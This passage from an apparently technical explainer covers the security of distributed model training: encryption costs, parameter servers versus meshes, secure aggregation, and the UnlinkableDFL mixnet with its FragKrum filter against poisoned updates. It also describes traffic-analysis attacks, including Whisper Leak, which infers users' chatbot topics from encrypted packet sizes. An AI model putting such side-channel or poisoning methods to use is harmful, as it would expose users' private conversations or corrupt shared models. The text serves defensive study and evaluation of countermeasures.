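| Encryption and decryption on one core | 80 s | 2.9 s |

The total falls by a factor of about 28. With 16-bit values in the ring, it would fall by a factor of about 14. Storage mainly reduces sending, because a peer encrypts and uploads its update once, however many others download it. If peers sent their updates directly to each other, each would encrypt and upload 19 copies.

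Each round has 20 minutes of computation and about 70 seconds of communication. Even at a tenth of the ceiling speed, encryption and decryption would take one core 29 seconds, and the work could be split across several cores. Lidin and colleagues didn't measure encryption overhead, but it can't have been a large part of the round.

The Covenant-72B paper gives the connection limits as 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, which can't be right. Uploading 2 GB at 110 Mbit/s takes 145 seconds, about twice the reported communication time of 70 seconds. Limits in megabytes per second would fit the reported time much better. A peer needs more than 4 Gbit/s to download 38 GB in 70 seconds, so this method is still far too demanding for most home connections.

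Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, tested how the method affects model quality, using 512-million-parameter models and eight workers. Ordinary training exchanged 1.02 GB at each of 2,445 steps, or 2.5 TB in all, and reached a loss of 2.69. Sending 3.12% of the values every 15 steps reduced the total to 2.8 GB, with a loss of 2.70. Compression and less frequent exchanges together therefore removed more than 99.8% of the bytes that would need encrypting, while the loss rose by 0.01. Sending only 0.78% of the values raised the loss to 2.79. Covenant-72B sends 64 of every 4,096 values, or 1.56%, which is between the two.

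### From a pipeline to a central server

Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, wanted to combine GPUs at several universities. They first planned to train models too large for any one site by using pipeline parallelism, which splits a model's layers into stages and places them at different sites. But neighbouring stages need direct connections, which university firewalls and NAT routers made unreliable.

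The team therefore switched to a *parameter server*, a central machine that holds the current weights. Each site trains a full copy of the model and sends its changes to the server at a set interval, such as every ten minutes. The server averages the changes and returns the new weights.

The team also replaced PyTorch's RPC framework with gRPC because PyTorch RPC is hard to run behind university firewalls. It expects the processes to form a mesh and typically needs many ports, which it assigns as the job runs, while the firewalls often require fixed rules. PyTorch RPC also has no authorization, though that wasn't the reason for the change. gRPC works over one port that the user chooses, and each site opens a persistent connection outward to the server, so a site's firewall only has to permit outgoing traffic to one known address and port.

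Luo, Cai and colleagues also argue that a server reduces the number of links from the order of *n*² to *n*. It made no such reduction in their test with GPT-2 Medium, because three workers, one at Ohio State University and two at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, need three links whether they connect to each other or to a server. A pipeline has only *n*−1 links in any case. The experiment supports the argument about firewalls, but not the one about the number of links.

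The paper describes the server as a single place to manage TLS and access control, but gives no settings for either. It doesn't specify whether the sites have certificates or whether TLS was on during the tests. Using gRPC doesn't guarantee TLS, since Ray also uses gRPC and leaves TLS off by default. A site that restarts authenticates with a one-time token, so a copy of the token stops working once the site has used the original, unlike a copy of Ray's reusable token. The paper doesn't explain who issues these tokens or how a site proves its identity when it first joins.

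The team plotted the delay in receiving gradients between the sites and AWS, which varied widely over time and from site to site, but the paper gives no average and no comparison with encryption off. Encryption time can be roughly estimated for another test, in which two sites trained a one-billion-parameter model and exchanged updates every 20 minutes. At 8 bits per value, each set of updates is about 1 GB before further compression, which one core could encrypt in less than 0.1 seconds.

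### Twenty links or 190

With 20 participants, a full mesh has 20 × 19/2 = 190 links to secure, and a hub has 20.

| 20 participants | Full mesh | Parameter server | Shared storage, as in Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 190 | 20 | 20 to the storage service |
| Participants that must accept incoming connections | At least 19 | None | None |
| Who checks identity | Every participant | The server | The blockchain and the storage service |
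| Who can read an update | Its recipients | The server's operator | Anyone |

A hub saves less work than the difference of 170 links suggests, because 20 certificates are enough for all 190 links. Its bigger advantage is simpler authorization. The operator can expel a participant immediately by changing one list, without waiting for a credential to expire as in Agora.

A hub can also limit the damage from a break-in. At the 0.1% chance of a break-in per machine assumed earlier, an average of about 0.4 machines would be compromised if all 20 participants accept commands from one another. The average falls to about 0.04 if they accept commands only from a hub and a compromised participant can't take over the hub. But a public server that everyone depends on is a more attractive target, and the hub loses this advantage if it is about 19 times as likely to be broken into as a participant.

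If 20 participants each send the 256 MB gradient from the earlier examples to a server with a 1 Gbit/s connection, the server needs 41 seconds to receive them all and another 41 to send out the results. In a ring with the same connection for every participant, the exchange takes about 4 seconds because the participants share the work. Parameter-server software can divide the server's role in the same way. *Revisiting Parameter Server in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a design in which every device stores and updates part of the model. This removes the bottleneck, but each device then has to exchange data with all the others, which again requires 190 links among 20 participants.

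Another option is to use several hubs. Luo, Cai and colleagues let nearby sites share a server, and the servers then average their results in a ring. Four groups of five sites would need 20 links between sites and servers, plus four between the servers.

A hub can be faster than an all-reduce when one participant has a slow connection. In *Di-PS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two with a 100-billion-parameter model on four clusters. As they slowed one cluster's link from 10 to 1 Gbit/s, communication time rose more for the all-reduce, which runs at the speed of its slowest link. Their system later trained a model of the same size across nine clusters, with more than 10,000 processors at its peak, and added less than 6% to the training time. The hub for that run needed at least 2,000 GB of memory, which the team spread over 16 servers coordinated by a leader.

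That leader failed once in 33 days, and recovery took 44 minutes. In separate tests, detecting the failure took nearly all of the recovery time, and restarting the leader took about 13 seconds. The clusters could keep training on their own in the meantime, so the failure delayed the exchange of updates but didn't stop training. The universities' system is more fragile because if its server fails, the team restarts the whole job from a copy of the model saved at one site.

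TLS keeps an update confidential only as far as the hub. If the hub only stores files, participants could encrypt each update themselves. The sender would encrypt the 2 GB file once with a fresh key, then encrypt that key separately for each recipient. This would add about 0.14 seconds of encryption at the throughput ceiling given earlier. It would be pointless in Covenant-72B, where anyone can join and become a recipient, but useful for a closed group of hospitals.

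A parameter server has to add the updates together, so it can't work with files encrypted in this way. *Secure aggregation* lets the server learn the sum without learning the individual updates. Each pair of participants agrees on random numbers, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel out in the total. With 20 participants, this takes 190 shared secrets, which they can derive from 20 public keys exchanged through the hub. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from testing each update separately, as Gauntlet does, so the participants would need another way to detect a malicious update.

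## UnlinkableDFL: hiding which nodes communicate

Secure aggregation hides what each participant's update contains, but neither it nor encryption stops someone watching the network from seeing who sent an update, when, and how large it was. Drawing conclusions from these facts is called *traffic analysis*. UnlinkableDFL, a research system from the University of Zurich, tries to prevent an observer from working out which node created a message. In its tests, an attacker identified the correct sender 99% of the time when nodes sent their updates directly and 8% of the time with full protection. The protection also made each training round more than six times as long.

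### What encrypted traffic reveals

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMPrism* how much an observer can learn about a training job without reading any messages. They built a diagnostic tool for training platform operators, whose customers keep their configurations private. The tool uses only network switch records, which list each transfer's addresses, start time, size and duration.

The tool first groups GPUs that exchange data into jobs, since GPUs in different jobs don't need to communicate. It then classifies each communicating pair by message size, because pipeline stages send each other messages of one constant size, while data-parallel gradients travel in pieces of several sizes. Longer pauses separate one training step from the next. From one minute of records, the tool found 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly identified every communicating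 pair as pipeline or data-parallel. Its reconstructed timeline of another job differed from PyTorch's records by less than 0.3%.

An eavesdropper with the same records could learn how many GPUs a customer uses and how the customer divides the model. They could also learn the model's size and training speed, which even a Lattica relay could estimate. IPsec probably wouldn't prevent this, because it leaves addresses, sizes and timing visible. However, the eavesdropper would need records from many switches and, to group GPUs within a machine, a map of the cluster.

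In *federated learning*, participants such as hospitals train a shared model on their own data and exchange only model updates, normally through a central server. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, used packet sizes and timing to tell whether participants were training a convolutional network, common for images, or a recurrent network, which processes sequences. Their best classifier was right every time, and two others were right on 22 of 23 recordings (95.7%). This is weak evidence because everything ran on one computer, and the convolutional networks learned from images while the recurrent ones learned from sunspot counts. The classifiers may have recognized the task or the model's size rather than its type.

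*FLARE* (2025) extended the idea to encrypted Wi-Fi and described how an attacker could use the result to slow a network selectively and prolong training. *FLINT* (2026) worked from 5G radio signals and found that coarse traffic statistics couldn't distinguish between modern families of models in that setting.

Inference traffic between nodes may reveal less, because every token's activation vector has the same size. If the nodes handle one request at a time, an observer can still count the vectors to get the length of the answer. The connection between the user and the service reveals more, because it carries the words themselves.

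### Whisper Leak: from the user to the model

Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model generates it. TLS encrypts each piece but adds the same number of bytes to each, so a piece containing "elephant" is still five bytes longer than one containing "cat". In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether the sequence of piece sizes and the pauses between pieces reveals what the user asked about. They studied traffic between users and models, not between training nodes.

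The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20. A classifier scored higher if it found the target conversations without flagging others, and guessing would score about 46%. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97%.

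The study also estimates what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For the same 17 models, every conversation the attacker flagged would be about the topic, provided the attacker sought only 5 to 20% of such conversations. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) warns that these are projections from limited data. For four models, precision drops to 10.5% when the attacker tries to find half the money-laundering conversations, which is exactly what a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, would produce. The 100% precision figures therefore seem to mean that there were no false alarms in a test of that size, which is too small to establish a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

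McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures on a model that proved hard to protect, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

| Countermeasure | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

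The researchers notified providers in June 2025, and OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed protections by October. Others declined or didn't reply. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral add random text of varying length, as Cloudflare had done in 2024 after an earlier attack. According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, this padding is on by default, and developers who trust their network can turn it off to save bandwidth.

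Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk to its own service, even though it still scores 92.9%. That judgment is reasonable for mass surveillance, where even a small error rate produces many false alarms. It is less reassuring for someone already under suspicion, because the observer has far fewer innocent conversations to sort through.

Traffic analysis can reveal other details too. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models was answering, and with 76.7% accuracy which of six kinds of question the user had asked. They kept the question fixed in the first test and the model fixed in the second, which made both tasks easier than they would be for a real eavesdropper.

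### How UnlinkableDFL sends an update

*UnlinkableDFL* (Feng, Grübl and colleagues, 2026) also uses padding and fake packets, but adds routes through other nodes. It is for *decentralized* federated learning, in which participants exchange updates directly, without a central server. The first version, from February 2026, used TCP connections. A mid-2026 revision, described below, uses QUIC.

1. *Connections.* Each node keeps long-lived QUIC connections to a few neighbours. Mutual TLS protects them, with certificates issued for that run.

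2. *Fragments.* The node arranges its update as one long list of numbers and cuts it into slices. Each slice carries its position in the list but no sender's name. The node then compresses the slices, by default to 8 bits per number or less.

3. *Equal packets.* The node pads every packet to the same length and wraps it in one layer of encryption for each stop on its route. Each relay removes a layer, which reveals only the next stop. The packet's bytes change completely each time, so an observer can't recognize it further along.

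4. *Random routes.* Every fragment takes its own randomly chosen route through other participants, by default with at most two hops.

5. *Mixing.* Each node gathers up to 100 packets in an outbox, shuffles them and holds each for about 0.1 seconds. If it has fewer than 100, it adds *cover packets*, which contain nothing useful but look the same to relays and observers.

6. *Receipts.* Each fragment includes an encrypted return route that works once. The recipient can use it to confirm delivery without learning who sent the fragment.

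A network of relays that shuffles messages this way is a *mixnet*, an idea the cryptographer David Chaum published in 1981. Chaum's relays only handled messages, whereas every participant in UnlinkableDFL both trains and relays. Recipients average the slices they have for each position and keep their own values where none arrived.

Mutual TLS lets a node identify the neighbour that delivered a packet, but the layers of encryption hide which node created it. In the prototype, the program that sets up an experiment generates the TLS certificates and the mixnet keys. A real network would need a safer arrangement, because anyone with copies of all the nodes' private mixnet keys could trace every packet.

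### What counts as unlinkable

Feng and colleagues define unlinkability as a limit on how well an attacker can guess. The attacker records network traffic *T*, works out the set *U* of nodes that could have sent a packet, and names the likeliest one. The attacker's advantage is the average, over all possible recordings, of

max P(sender = *u* | *T*) − 1/|*U*|

where the maximum is over all nodes *u* in *U*. If 12 nodes could have sent a packet and the likeliest has a 20% chance of being the sender, the difference is 20 − 8.3 = 11.7 percentage points. A system is ε-unlinkable if no attacker of the permitted kind has an advantage above ε.

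This measure doesn't account for the number of candidates. If only two nodes could have sent a packet and both are equally likely, the attacker is right half the time but has no advantage. Any report of ε therefore has to include the number of candidates. In the default test network, each node has four neighbours and packets make at most two hops, so at most 12 of the other 31 nodes can be the sender. The 8% success rate is about what random guessing among 12 nodes would give.

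UnlinkableDFL assumes an attacker who can watch every link in the network and control some of the nodes. These nodes follow the protocol but report what they see to the attacker. If the attacker controls a tenth of the relays and a route uses two chosen at random, the attacker controls both 1% of the time.

The definition excludes attackers who drop, delay or alter packets. This omission is significant because an internet provider could hold back one node's traffic and watch which fragments stop arriving elsewhere. The definition also excludes anything a recipient learns from the decrypted fragments. The system doesn't hide who takes part in the run, since each node's connections to its neighbours remain visible.

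The 8% figure comes from one attack, which combines the last relay seen, the timing of packets and each node's recent traffic volume, and another attack might do better. Larger outboxes make it harder to follow a packet through a relay. An attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the right packet from an outbox of 100, but many of the wrong packets lead back to the same few possible senders. Beyond some point, only increasing the number of possible senders makes the real one harder to identify.

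### What the protection costs

Feng and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier with about 60,000 weights, on 32 nodes in the main experiments and up to 100 in others. They used the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They also ran the system with mixing turned off.

| | Mixing off | Mixing on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per round | 6.3 s | 40.5 s | 6.4 times |
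| Processor time | 6.6 s | 14.2 s | 2.2 times |
| Data sent | 12 MB | 60 MB | 5 times |

The increases combine the effects of routing, layered encryption, delays and cover packets. The comparison doesn't isolate mutual TLS, but earlier figures suggest that it adds very little overhead. At the 0.9 milliseconds per handshake that Klaehn measured for iroh, a node's four handshakes would take under 4 milliseconds for the whole run. Encrypting and decrypting 60 MB at a tenth of the AES-GCM ceiling would take about 0.09 seconds, less than 1% of the processor time with mixing on.

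Mixing barely affected accuracy. With 100 nodes, the accuracy curves with and without mixing overlapped on all three datasets. Fedstellar, a comparable system without anonymity, learned faster on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but was behind on CIFAR-10. In the February version, accuracy on MNIST stayed above 85% with up to 12 nodes.

The default settings would be far too slow for a large model. An outbox that releases 100 packets every 0.1 seconds sends at most 1,000 a second. At 1,200 bytes per packet, one copy of the 256 MB gradient from earlier examples would take at least three and a half minutes to leave the node, compared with 10 seconds on an ordinary 200 Mbit/s connection. Relayed packets would also use some of this capacity. An operator could enlarge the outbox or shorten the delay, though shorter delays mean more cover packets whenever a node has little to send. The fivefold increase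 in data might be smaller for a large model, because a busy outbox needs fewer cover packets.

All the nodes ran on one machine, so the tests didn't include home routers, slow uploads, lost packets or the long, uneven delays of the internet. Those delays could make the attacker's timing less reliable, but they could also reveal which links a packet crossed. Each fragment depends on several participants' connections, so one slow home connection could delay many other nodes' updates.

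### Anonymity makes it hard to expel a node

Agora can refuse to renew the credential of a node that sends false weights. A node in UnlinkableDFL can't tell whose credential to refuse, because the neighbour that delivered a bad fragment may only have relayed it.

Feng and colleagues filter out bad slices without identifying who sent them. Their method, FragKrum, compares all the slices a node has received for the same part of the model. If there are *n* slices, of which at most *B* are malicious, FragKrum adds up each slice's squared distances to its *n* − *B* − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the slice with the lowest total. This works if honest slices resemble each other and *n* is greater than 2*B* + 2. A node with its own slice and one from each of 12 others can tolerate five malicious slices.

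In tests with 20 nodes, FragKrum remained effective as long as it had enough slices to compare, even though some nodes trained on false labels, sent random noise or reversed the signs of their updates. Plain averaging was vulnerable to large false values. But FragKrum keeps only one slice and discards the rest, including honest slices that differ because their owners have unusual data. It can also select a malicious slice that is close to the honest ones, a weakness it shares with Psyche's comparison of duplicate work.

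The guarantee depends on the number of malicious slices, regardless of how many nodes send them. If one node can send six slightly different slices for the same part of the model, it exceeds the limit of five by itself, and deleting exact duplicates won't stop it. The organizer could issue each admitted node a fixed number of tokens per round using *blind signatures*, which let a fragment's recipient verify a token without revealing which node it was issued to. Each fragment would have to include an unused token. This would limit how much a malicious node could send, but it wouldn't identify the node.

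A fragment's contents may identify its sender. In another experiment, a curious recipient kept an update from the first round and compared later fragments with it. The recipient could often group fragments from the same sender, especially when nodes had very different data and sent complete updates. Matching a group to a particular node was harder. Nodes could use this method to look for the source of bad fragments, but it also works on honest nodes, and hiding the similarities to protect them would protect a malicious node too.
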